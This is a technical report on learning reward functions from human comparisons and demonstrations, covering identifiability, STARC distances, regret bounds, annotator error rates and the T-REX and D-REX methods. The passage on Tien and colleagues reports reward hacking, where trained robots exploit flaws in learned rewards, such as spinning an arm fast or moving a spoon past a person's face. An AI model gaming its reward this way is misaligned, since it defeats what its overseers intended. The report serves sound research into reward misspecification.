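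The volume of the feasible set can also include differences between rewards that don't affect behaviour. Suppose a robot always moves at half a metre per second, and its two features are metres travelled and seconds taken. Only w_metre + 2w_second matters, so the weights (−3, 0), (−1, −1) and (1, −2) all give the same return for every route. Once the learner knows that shorter routes are better, half the disc remains. Every weight vector in that half ranks all routes correctly, so no further comparison will reduce it.

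Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify all such differences for general reward functions. Two rewards rank every policy the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The simplest change is multiplying the reward by a positive number.

Another is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number h(s) and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a robot might gain a point on reaching the upper floor and lose it on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −h(s₀), which is the same for all trajectories that start in the same state.

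The remaining change applies when an action can lead to several states. It shifts reward between those outcomes while keeping the action's expected reward the same. This can't happen with a reward of the form w·φ(s), because it depends only on the current state.

### What unlimited comparisons can settle

Even if a person compared every pair of trajectories without a mistake, the learner would know only their ranking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that this ranking may not be enough to find the best policy when the outcomes of actions are uncertain.

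Suppose the robot can either go straight through, which takes four actions and crosses one mud patch, or take a lift that works half the time. The lift trip takes two actions if the lift works and ten if it doesn't. The table compares the true weights with a false alternative.

| Weights | Lift works | Straight through | Lift fails | Average for the lift | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −1), true | −2 | −7 | −10 | −6 | Lift |
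| (−1, −1), false | −2 | −5 | −10 | −6 | Straight through |

Both sets of weights put the three trajectories in the same order, so comparing the trajectories with each other cannot eliminate the false weights. But choosing between the two policies requires knowing how much better one trajectory is than another. The learner could ask the person whether a 50% chance of each lift outcome is better than going straight through. This question has the normal (−1, 2), and a truthful answer eliminates the false weights. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between all such lotteries determine the reward up to positive scaling, shaping that gives every starting state the same number, and the reward for steps the agent can never reach.

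Surprisingly, human error can provide the missing information too. Under the earlier model of error with β = 1, a person prefers going straight through to a failed lift trip 95.3 percent of the time if the true weights are (−3, −1), and 99.3 percent of the time if they are (−1, −1). By asking the same question many times, the learner can tell the two apart. If the person can also compare fragments of trajectories, including a single step with no step at all, Skalse and colleagues show that the answer frequencies fix the reward of every possible step:

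R = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability that the person prefers taking the step. They caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the error and on unlimited data. People who made mistakes in some other pattern could lead the learner to the wrong reward.

Neither kind of comparison gives any information about the reward for steps that are impossible in the training environment. Rewards learned from demonstrations can transfer even less well. Skalse and Abate study three standard models of how a demonstrator behaves, with rewards that may depend on the next state. If the transition probabilities differ at all between the training environment and the new one, two rewards that both fit the demonstrations perfectly can be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any environment where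 actions make a difference.

### Measuring the error in behaviour

The most direct measure of a learned reward is regret, the true return an agent loses by following the policy that is best under the learned reward instead of the one that is truly best. For linear rewards, a short argument connects regret to the angle θ, as long as θ is at most 90 degrees. Let d be the expected feature counts of the truly best policy minus those of the policy the agent adopts. The adopted policy is best under the learned weights ŵ, so ŵ·d cannot be positive, and d is at least 90 degrees from ŵ. It must then be at least 90 − θ degrees from w*. If w* has length 1, it follows that

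regret = w*·d ≤ |d| sin θ

The loss from an error of 10 degrees is therefore at most 17 percent of |d|. At 76.6 degrees the limit rises to 97 percent, so the bound gives almost no protection.

Regret may be zero long before the feasible set is small, though. Every weight vector in the robot's 15.3-degree wedge ranks its three routes correctly, so none of them causes regret in that building, even if the short detour closes. A learner that knows only the best route can't rule out the weights (−10, −1), which have zero regret while the short detour is open and a regret of two points when it closes.

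A distance between reward functions should reflect these consequences, but the ordinary distance doesn't. A reward and the same reward multiplied by 1,000 are far apart, even though they rank every policy the same way. A reward with tiny values is close to its exact opposite, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023), short for standardised reward comparison, removes the harmless differences before measuring. To compare two rewards, it first replaces each with a single representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping, or by shifting reward between the outcomes of an action. It then divides each representative by its size and measures the distance between the two results.

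For the first step, one can choose any policy π and replace each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under π, and E averages over the possible next states S′. Shaping changes the reward and V in ways that cancel out. In the version of the metric that Skalse and Abate use as their standard, the final distance is halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. Applied directly to two weight vectors at angle θ, the last two steps give sin(θ/2), which is 0.09 at 10 degrees and 0.62 at 76.6.

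Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the learned reward. The loss in true return, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some such pair of policies, the loss is also at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. They argue that two earlier reward distances, EPIC and DARD, lack these guarantees, and report that STARC can track worst-case regret much more closely in experiments. However, STARC depends on how the environment behaves, which EPIC was designed to avoid, so a small STARC distance in one building does not guarantee a small distance in another.

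A learner doesn't know the true reward, so it can't calculate how far its estimate is from it. But it can look for two members of the feasible set that are far apart and ask a question that separates them. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, similarly choose questions by considering how badly the best behaviour for one candidate reward would perform under another. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, adapt information gain so that the learner tries to identify the reward only up to a class of rewards with similar consequences, such as the same ranking of behaviours. In the example with metres and seconds, the learner could stop once it knew that shorter routes were better.

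Volume is still useful. A learner can estimate it by checking random weight vectors against the answers, without planning or a model of the environment. To calculate regret, it has to find the best policy for each candidate, and there may be thousands of candidates. The information from successive answers also adds up, whereas regret can stay the same for many answers and then fall to zero with the next. Volume also gives the minimum numbers of answers in the first table, because a set can't fit inside a narrow cap if its volume is larger than the cap's.

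### Choosing one reward from the set

The error of the final reward also depends on which member of the feasible set the learner picks. Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups. "Best-case" methods accept any reward that fits the data, which works well only if that reward happens to be a good one. "Worst-case" methods look for the policy that minimises the largest regret over the feasible set. These methods can be overly cautious and hard to compute, and their result depends on the limits placed on the rewards. The third group minimises the average regret.

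The policy with the lowest average regret over the feasible set is the best policy for the set's centroid, which is its average reward. A policy's regret under a reward is the best possible return minus the policy's return, and only the second term depends on the policy, so minimizing average regret means maximizing average return. Because returns are linear in the reward, a policy's average return over the set equals its return under the centroid.

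For the robot, the mud penalty at the centroid is 2.9 times the action penalty, close to the true ratio of three. The centroid's ratio is also much less sensitive to units than volume is. Across the three sets of units above, the ratio stays between 2.86 and 3.15 when converted back to patches and actions, while the remaining fraction varies by a factor of almost 15.

However, the centroid can't add information that wasn't in the answers. After seven isotropic random constraints on a reward with a hundred features, the average survivor is 87 degrees from w*, and the centroid is about 78 degrees from it, as calculated for this report. The centroid is clearly better, but it still gets 43 percent of new comparisons wrong.

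Lazzati and Metelli find an exact formula for the centroid of the feasible set, given demonstrations from an optimal expert and the limits they place on the rewards. In every state the expert visited, the expert's action gets a reward of 1 and all other actions get 0. They tested this reward in a 10 by 10 grid where the movement controls were the reverse of those in the expert's grid. The resulting agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. Averaging over all the rewards consistent with the data therefore comes close to imitation, and may not recover the expert's purpose.

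In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from several imperfect demonstrators, assuming that each one's return is within a known margin of the best possible. These margins impose linear constraints on the reward, but the feasible set still includes useless rewards, such as one that gives every action in every state the same value. To avoid these, the method chooses the reward that maximizes the gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known to be worse.

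They judge the feasible set by regret instead of volume. Regret here is the furthest the truly best behaviour could fall short of optimal under any reward in the set. In one experiment, a 20 by 20 grid contained 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one of them. Under the chosen reward, the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal by an average of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits a single reward to all the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

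Kim and colleagues also prove that a good feasible set doesn't help a method that doesn't use it. They construct data for which optimising any reward in the feasible set gives almost optimal behaviour. On the same data, fitting a reward to rankings by maximum likelihood, as Brown and colleagues do, still gives one whose best behaviour falls short of optimal by a fixed amount.

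## Why can random constraints not be drawn from the true reward in practice?

After Corollary 1, Brown and colleagues remark that sampling random half-space constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice. They don't give reasons. Their substitute is to rank trajectories automatically by adding noise to a policy. A half-space constraint has a normal, which comes from two trajectories, and a sign, which comes from the true reward. Both are hard to obtain in the form the corollary requires.

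### Someone has to stand in for the true reward

Computing the sign of w*·(Φ_A − Φ_B) requires w*, which is what the constraints are meant to help find. In simulations, researchers write a true reward themselves and hide it from the learner. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, uses simulated labels to avoid collecting preferences from people. In a real application, a person has to judge whether A or B is better. Brown and colleagues call ranking by hand "tedious and error prone", and add that demonstrations of similar quality are difficult to rank.

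Even a careful person may not judge by the return. Many methods show people short segments of trajectories and assume that they prefer the one with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards inside the segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested this assumption on recorded human choices and found that where a segment starts and ends also influences people, independently of its partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) treats regret as the better model of real preferences. The regret of a segment is how much return an agent loses by following the segment and then acting optimally, compared with acting optimally from the segment's start.

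In the delivery robot example, a wrong assumption about how people compare clips can eliminate the true weights. Suppose a person sees two clips of four actions each. In the first, the robot goes straight through a mud patch and reaches the door. In the second, it paces back and forth at the start. The first clip has a lower partial return (−7 versus −4) but also a lower regret (1 point versus 4), and most people would prefer it. A learner that assumes people prefer the higher partial return turns this answer into the constraint w_mud > 0 and wrongly concludes that mud is good.

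In the 2022 study, a learner that assumed partial returns did worse on the first batch of data than an agent acting uniformly at random. The researchers collected a second batch only to help that learner. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the two models coincide if actions have certain outcomes and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The robot's three routes meet these conditions, so the earlier examples hold under either model. But a learner that only asks about such pairs misses some constraints. Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons between trajectories with the same starting state leave more ambiguity than comparisons between any two trajectories, unless the same-start comparisons already imply every ranking across starting states.

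### Normals come from what the agent can do

An isotropic random constraint requires two trajectories whose feature counts differ in a direction picked at random, and the environment may not allow any such pair. The theorem of Larian and colleagues about two environments, which came up in connection with the size of R, has a short proof that shows what this costs. Take every difference in feature counts that the first environment can produce, and let V be everything one can build from these differences by scaling and adding. If V isn't the whole space, some direction u is perpendicular to all of it. For any number ε and any difference d in the first environment,

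(w* + εu)·d = w*·d

so w* + εu ranks every pair of trajectories there exactly as w* does, however large ε is. If the second environment produces a difference d′ outside V, one can choose u to be the part of d′ that is perpendicular to V. Then u·d′ is not zero, and a large enough ε with the right sign makes w* + εu get that comparison wrong. The robot whose routes all disturbed the same number of people was a case of this, with u along the axis of the third weight.

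The theorem only distinguishes directions that exist from directions that don't. If one pair of trajectories in a million differs in some feature, the direction exists, but random comparisons will almost never include it. Larian and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in LavaMiniGrid, a set of small grids in which an agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. The true reward has four weighted features: distance to the goal (−1), standing on lava (−8), standing next to lava (−2), and a penalty for each step (−0.05). Standing on lava has by far the largest weight, but randomly sampled pairs of trajectories rarely differed in lava contact, so many comparisons gave no information about it.

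Larian and colleagues don't say how rare the informative pairs were. If one pair in twenty differed in lava contact, seven random comparisons would have a 70 percent chance of containing no such pair. A learner would need 59 comparisons for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Emergency stops worked better than comparisons in LavaMiniGrid when both were sampled randomly. An emergency stop compares the rest of a run with standing still from some moment on, so its normal involves only the features along that one run. Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback, stops therefore leave more ambiguity than comparisons. But the stops in LavaMiniGrid clustered just before the agent entered lava, where the most important weight matters, while the comparisons rarely involved that weight's feature.

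Larian and colleagues repeated the random draws 100 times for each number of queries in the two-feature grid where comparisons needed 15 to 20 queries to come close to demonstrations. A single demonstration left only a narrow region of possible reward functions, and further ones changed little. One passage says that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the number of queries grows, but in the measurements up to 20 queries, comparisons only approach demonstrations.

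The remaining volume levelled off at a much larger value for corrections, in which a person replaces a run with a better one from the same starting state, and at a larger value still for emergency stops. In both cases, the normals of later constraints mostly repeated the directions of earlier ones. With isotropic constraints, the volume shrinks more slowly as constraints are added but never levels off.

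### Choosing the environments as well as the questions

If one environment can't supply all the normals, a teacher can use several. Larian and colleagues' method first picks environments one at a time, each time choosing the one that covers the most new constraints. It then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments by the same rule. For comparison, a uniform method samples feedback at random across the environments, with the same total budget.

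The experiments compared selected feedback with uniform sampling on 50 LavaMiniGrid layouts and 50 grids of 6 by 6 cells. Ten of each were held out for evaluation, and every experiment was repeated ten times. Rewards learned from selected feedback led to no regret in the held-out 6 by 6 grids, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used, and to almost none in LavaMiniGrid. Uniform sampling left clearly more regret in both. The selected feedback also covered every distinct constraint that the training environments could produce, while uniform sampling covered a small fraction of them.

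The table gives the average number of environments each method drew on.

| Feedback | 6 × 6 grids, selected | 6 × 6 grids, uniform | LavaMiniGrid, selected | LavaMiniGrid, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

For comparisons in LavaMiniGrid, the two methods used almost the same number of environments, 7.5 and 7.9, so the difference in regret must come mainly from which environments and pairs the teacher picked. Emergency stops needed the most environments there, and even the selected stops were not always enough. In a map of all 50 layouts, they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three kinds of feedback left none.

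The teacher in these experiments knows the true reward and never makes a mistake. The results therefore show how good a set of constraints can be, but not how a learner who doesn't know the true reward would find it. Part of the method might still work for such a learner, since the dynamics of an environment are enough to list the normals of its comparisons up to their signs. A person would still have to supply the signs, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work.

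### A finite set of trajectories

In practice, people usually compare trajectories from a fixed collection. Once they have compared every pair, the learner has a complete ranking and can learn nothing more from it. R is what remains of the starting set at that point, and the proof of Corollary 1 assumes it is negligible.

The average remaining fraction is at least one divided by the number of possible rankings, by the same argument about squares used earlier for k answers. With few features, Cover's formula gives the number of rankings. With many features, m trajectories can have up to m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 rankings.

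| Trajectories | Comparisons | Least left on average, 2 features | 3 features | Many features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% | 1.4% | 0.83% |
| 10 | 45 | 1.1% | 0.06% | 0.00003% |
| 20 | 190 | 0.26% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

With two features, even all 45 comparisons between ten trajectories can't reduce the ambiguity by 99 percent on average. With many features, the limit soon comes from the theorem about directions rather than the floor on volume. The differences between ten trajectories span at most nine dimensions, so if the reward has 2,000 features, at least 1,991 independent directions are perpendicular to every normal. The true weights can shift along any of these directions without changing any answer. Constraining every direction requires at least 2,001 trajectories.

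The remaining ambiguity depends on the environment as well as the number of trajectories. Among the 200 random layouts that Larian and colleagues tested, those that left the most ambiguity typically had more grey cells, which made the feature counts of the optimal routes more similar. The test used complete optimal demonstrations, so a full set of comparisons could narrow the sets of possible rewards further.

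### Features that move together

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every question shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. If we score size and redness as 1 or 0, every normal is (1, 1) and every answer gives the constraint w_size + w_red > 0. A reward for size and a reward for redness both satisfy this constraint, so repeating the question would not separate them.

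Most correlations between features are imperfect, but they still slow the learner down. LavaMiniGrid contains a natural example, since an agent usually stands next to lava before stepping on it. Suppose the differences in size and redness follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.99. The reward for size and the reward for redness then rank a pair differently with probability arccos(0.99)/π, or 4.5 percent. If the true reward is for size, the redness reward has a 72 percent chance of remaining consistent with seven random comparisons. Under isotropic constraints the chance would be 0.78 percent, because the two weight vectors are at right angles. A 99 percent chance of eliminating the redness reward therefore requires 100 comparisons instead of seven.

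Testing the learned reward on new comparisons may not expose the error, since the redness reward gets 95.5 percent of them right as long as the correlation holds. Tien, He and colleagues, including Brown, ran into this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch. For each task, they trained a neural network on 52,326 comparisons, one for every pair of 324 trajectories, with labels that followed the true reward without error. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

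| Task | Correct on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were inaccurate in states that the training trajectories did not cover. In the reaching task, speed was weakly correlated with reward in the training data, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The robot exploited this by folding its arm and spinning very fast. It scored 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the robot that had learned to reach the target. In the feeding task, almost all training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to minimise the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which is negative behind the head, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the person's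 face.

The network could form its own features, so this is not a direct test of Corollary 1, which assumes fixed ones. But it shows that the number of comparisons alone is a poor guide to how far the reward has been narrowed down. The corollary would put the remaining fraction after 52,326 random constraints at 1/2^52,326. In the reaching task, performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features such as joint speeds. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the distance to the mouth, which the true reward depends on.

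Hwang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by asking people for a reason as well as an answer. In their simulated tasks, a robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube is always the same colour during training. After 1,000 comparisons about which cube to pick up, a reward fitted to answers alone got 98.0 percent of new comparisons right. When the colours were swapped, accuracy fell to 54.0 percent, close to guessing. With camera images as input, it fell to 16.7 percent, so the reward depended mostly on colour.

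The method attaches a reason, such as "the cube is larger", to each answer. It splits the network's representation of a trajectory into a part along the direction of the reason and a part perpendicular to it, and requires the first part to explain the preference. This raised accuracy with swapped colours to 82.0 percent, and to 78.3 percent when only a quarter of the answers came with a reason. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 200, the method reached 91.3 percent, while the competing methods barely improved. It was not the best in every task, and both the answers and the reasons were simulated, so the reasons were always true. Still, a reason can supply a missing direction that more comparisons of the same kind cannot.

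### Wrong answers

Even when the normals are good, a person's wrong answers can eliminate the true weights. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the true weights survive k constraints with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, this probability is 48 percent after the seven constraints that Corollary 1 prescribes for a 99 percent reduction, and 12 percent after 20 constraints.

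A learner that allows for mistakes can avoid this, but it needs more answers. Even if it knows the error rate p, the best possible question yields at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy. That is 0.53 bits for p = 0.1 and 0.19 bits for p = 0.25. At an error rate of 25 percent, a learner therefore needs at least 5.3 times as many answers as it would from someone who never errs. It needs even more if the questions are random, because random questions yield less than one bit even without errors.

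The usual remedy is to weight hypotheses instead of deleting them, which is how volume removal handles human mistakes. The model of human error in the earlier examples, where β measures reliability, is the Bradley–Terry model (1952).

Suppose the person mistakenly says that going straight through is better than the short detour. Strict elimination would permanently remove the robot's true weights (−3, −1). Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, this answer has a 27 percent chance if the true weights are right and a 73 percent chance if the false weights (−1, −1) are. The mistake therefore shifts the odds towards the false weights by a factor of 2.7, and each correct answer shifts them back by the same factor. After seven correct answers and three wrong ones, the odds favour the true weights by 2.7⁴, or about 55 to 1.

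Every weight vector keeps some probability, so progress has to be measured by something such as the entropy of the learner's beliefs instead of a percentage of the volume. The length of w also begins to matter, since doubling all the weights has the same effect on the predicted answers as doubling β. Many learners, including the one that Brown and colleagues train, fit only the most likely reward instead of tracking all the probabilities.

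Nobody can observe w*, so we can't directly measure how often people err, but we can measure how often two answers to the same question agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. Agreement was higher for law than for the arts. Lv and colleagues deliberately made the pairs hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question.

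People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, and picked the same side in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. When they had originally found one response only slightly better, they picked the same side in 17 of 29 cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same response to the same question 87 one time and 54 another. That analysis covers only inconsistent cases, so it gives no error rate.

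Agreement can be much higher. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators used a written rubric to choose the better of two agent trajectories, a task closer to the comparisons considered here. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was between 0.71 and 0.86, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. But the researchers had already removed pairs on which automated judges gave inconsistent verdicts.

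If two answers are each wrong with probability p, independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table uses this formula to convert agreement rates into error rates, then gives the minimum number of answers needed for 6.64 bits, the amount required for a 99 percent reduction.

| Comparisons | Agreement | Implied error rate | Bits per answer, at most | Answers for 6.64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
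| No errors | 100% | 0% | 1 | 7 |
| Agent trajectories, filtered pairs | about 86–93% | 4–8% | 0.60–0.77 | 9–12 |
| Research reports, hard pairs | 71.4% | 17% | 0.34 | 20 |
| Chatbot responses, same person | 68.0% | 20% | 0.28 | 24 |
| The same, slight preferences only | 58.6% | 29% | 0.13 | 52 |

These conversions are rough because they treat all pairs as equally hard, and the last two rows are based on few comparisons. They also don't count mistakes that people make consistently, such as overlooking the same flaw both times. Two people may also disagree because they want different things, in which case there is no single w* to find.

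Consistent mistakes are a problem for the Bradley–Terry model too, because it assumes that errors are independent and occur mostly in close cases. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect people: some who erred as the model predicts with β = 1, some who gave less weight to early rewards, some who skipped pairs of poor trajectories, and some who answered wrongly at random 10 percent of the time. All four made the resulting behaviour much worse, even though accuracy on test comparisons stayed high and, for two of them, was at least as high as with perfect answers.

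### Rewards that the features can't express

All of this assumes that the true reward is some weighted sum of the features. Suppose instead that the owner loses 3 points if the robot crosses any mud, however many patches it crosses, because the wheels need washing once. The features still count patches and actions. The owner truthfully says that the short detour (no mud, six actions) is better than going straight through (one patch, four actions), so w_mud < 2w_action. The owner also says that crossing four patches in four actions is better than a clean route of eight actions, so w_mud > w_action. Both constraints can hold only if both weights are positive, which would reward the robot for crossing mud and taking extra actions. The owner then says that the short detour is better than the long one, which requires w_action to be negative, so no weights satisfy all three constraints.

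The three truthful answers leave an empty set, so measured by volume they have reduced the ambiguity by 100 percent. A learner that uses the Bradley–Terry model would avoid the empty set, but it would settle on a compromise reward function that scores some routes wrongly, and more answers would make it more confident in that function.

Brown and colleagues' guarantee for outperforming a demonstrator allows for such a mismatch, because it limits only the largest error in any state, whatever the cause. Comparisons can reduce the error that comes from wrong weights, but not the error that would remain with the best possible weights.

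A more flexible model doesn't always solve the problem. In the itch-scratching task, a scratch counts only if the robot touches the target at some distance from the last point of contact and without too much force. Tien and colleagues gave the network all the information needed to determine whether a scratch counted, along with more comparisons, a larger network, error-free answers and no irrelevant features. It still failed to learn the scratching motion. Performance improved sharply once they added a feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully.

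Leaving out a feature can be just as harmful. When Tien and colleagues hid the food's position from the reward network in the feeding task, the success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent because the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99.0 percent of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to act on it.

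## How well do automatically ranked trajectories replace them?

Because people are slow and make mistakes, Brown and colleagues looked for a way to get comparisons without them. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), adds random noise to a policy to make it worse, then assumes that trajectories with less noise are better. Policies trained on the resulting rewards often outperformed the demonstrator. But the half-space constraints from these comparisons are far from random, so this success is little evidence for Corollary 1.

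### Learning a reward from a ranking

D-REX builds on an earlier method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which still needs someone to rank the trajectories. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, train a neural network that gives every state a reward. The learned return Ĵ of a trajectory is the sum of these rewards, and the loss for each ranked pair is

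log(1 + exp(−(Ĵ_better − Ĵ_worse)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, fitted by maximum likelihood. The loss is 0.69 if the network gives both trajectories the same return, 0.31 if it gives the better one a return one point higher, and 5.01 if it gives the better one a return five points lower. Once training has made the total loss small, a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest learned return.

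A dozen ranked trajectories make only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short snippets cut from them. Each snippet gets the rank of its trajectory, which makes some labels wrong because a bad trajectory can contain a good stretch.

In a test on eight Atari games, T-REX started from 12 trajectories per game, ranked by their true scores, and beat the best of them in seven games. In four, it more than doubled the best trajectory's score. To test human rankings, Brown and colleagues asked online workers to compare videos of the same trajectories and took the most common of six answers for each pair. These labels were between 63 and 88 percent accurate, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

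Trajectories can also be ranked automatically, by the order in which an agent produced them while learning. In most tests with simulated robots, this worked about as well as the true ranking. However, it requires a record of the agent improving, whereas D-REX can start from a single finished demonstration.

### Replacing the ranking with noise

D-REX has five steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state.
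2. Add noise. With probability ε, replace the cloned policy's action with one picked uniformly at random, and repeat this for several values of ε.
3. Rank every trajectory above those with more noise. Trajectories with the same noise level count as equal.
4. Fit a reward to the ranking with the T-REX loss.
5. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises this reward.

For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues generated five trajectories at each of 20 noise levels from 0 to 95 percent, which gives 4,750 pairs with different noise levels. For Atari games, they generated 20 trajectories at each of five levels, which gives 4,000 such pairs.

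The labels are correct only if noise makes behaviour worse. Suppose there are m possible actions, exactly one is right in each state, and the cloned policy picks it with probability c. With noise, the chance of the right action is

(1 − ε)c + ε/m

which falls as ε rises whenever c is larger than 1/m, that is, whenever the clone does better than guessing. If m is large and c = 0.6, a run of 1,000 steps contains about 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at 50 percent noise and 1,000 at full noise. In long runs, the actual number is very likely to be close to these averages.

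This argument, from an appendix by Brown and colleagues, treats the clone as equally reliable in every state and counts mistakes regardless of how much each one lowers the return. They also adapt a known bound on how mistakes compound, in which the possible loss grows with the noise. The actual loss need not grow with it, so they have not proved their claim that returns fall with high probability at each higher noise level. On the *D-REX Project Page*, they assume only that returns fall on average as noise increases, which allows individual labels to be wrong.

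In their measurements on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased. The exception was in the Atari games, where a cloned policy without any noise often got stuck, for example by never releasing a new ball in Breakout. A little noise fixed this, so they set the lowest noise level for reward learning at 2 percent.

### Half-spaces that point the same way

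Even when all the labels are right, noise-ranked pairs produce only a narrow range of half-spaces. As the noise level ε rises, the average feature counts move from those of the cloned policy to those of a random one. If they move in a straight line, the average half-space normal has the same direction for every pair of noise levels, so thousands of comparisons narrow down the reward little more than one constraint would.

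Suppose the delivery robot's demonstrator takes the long detour, which crosses no mud and takes nine actions. The robot crosses two mud patches and takes 15 actions at 50 percent noise, and crosses four and takes 21 at full noise. The three possible comparisons have the normals (−2, −6), (−2, −6) and (−4, −12), so they all give the same constraint, w_mud + 3w_action < 0, which leaves half of the disc.

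Real trajectories vary around these averages, which spreads the normals out. But as long as more noise always adds both mud and actions, any pair of negative weights on them satisfies every constraint, so the remaining fraction never falls below 25 percent. Two truthful comparisons between the robot's original routes left 4.2 percent. Ranking by noise can establish that mud and extra actions are both bad, but not how many extra actions are worth taking to avoid a mud patch.

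If every constraint's normal lies within 30 degrees of one shared direction, all weight vectors within 60 degrees of that direction satisfy every constraint, however many pairs the learner collects. These vectors make up 33 percent of the starting volume with two features, 25 percent with three and 5.9 percent with ten. With ten features, five isotropic random constraints leave less than that on average. With hundreds of features, the fraction is practically zero, so it no longer limits how far the volume can shrink.

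When two runs have similar noise levels, chance differences between them outweigh the effect of noise, so these pairs have more varied normals but are often mislabeled. Brown and colleagues discarded pairs of robot trajectories whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because this made training more stable. That removed 85 of the 190 combinations of noise levels, including those with the most varied normals.

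The D-REX paper describes noise injection as an efficient heuristic for generating demonstrations under different dynamics, and cites Amin and Singh's theorem that a logarithmic number of such demonstrations is enough. The theorem doesn't apply to D-REX, because it assumes an agent that behaves optimally in each environment. Random actions resemble a change in how the environment responds, but a cloned policy doesn't adapt to them.

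A reward from such a large feasible set, a quarter of the disc, can still be useful. If both of the robot's weights are negative, the short detour beats the long one because it takes fewer actions and crosses no more mud. The robot will therefore take either the short detour (−6) or the straight route (−7), both of which are better than the demonstrator's −9.

### Tests against the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX using partly trained agents as demonstrators. They gave it one demonstration for each of two robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo (the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah) and ten for each of seven Atari games. The table shows average true scores. The last column gives the scores of an agent trained on a reward of one point per time step, whatever happens in the game. They tested this agent only on Atari.

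| Task | Best demonstration | Cloned policy | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

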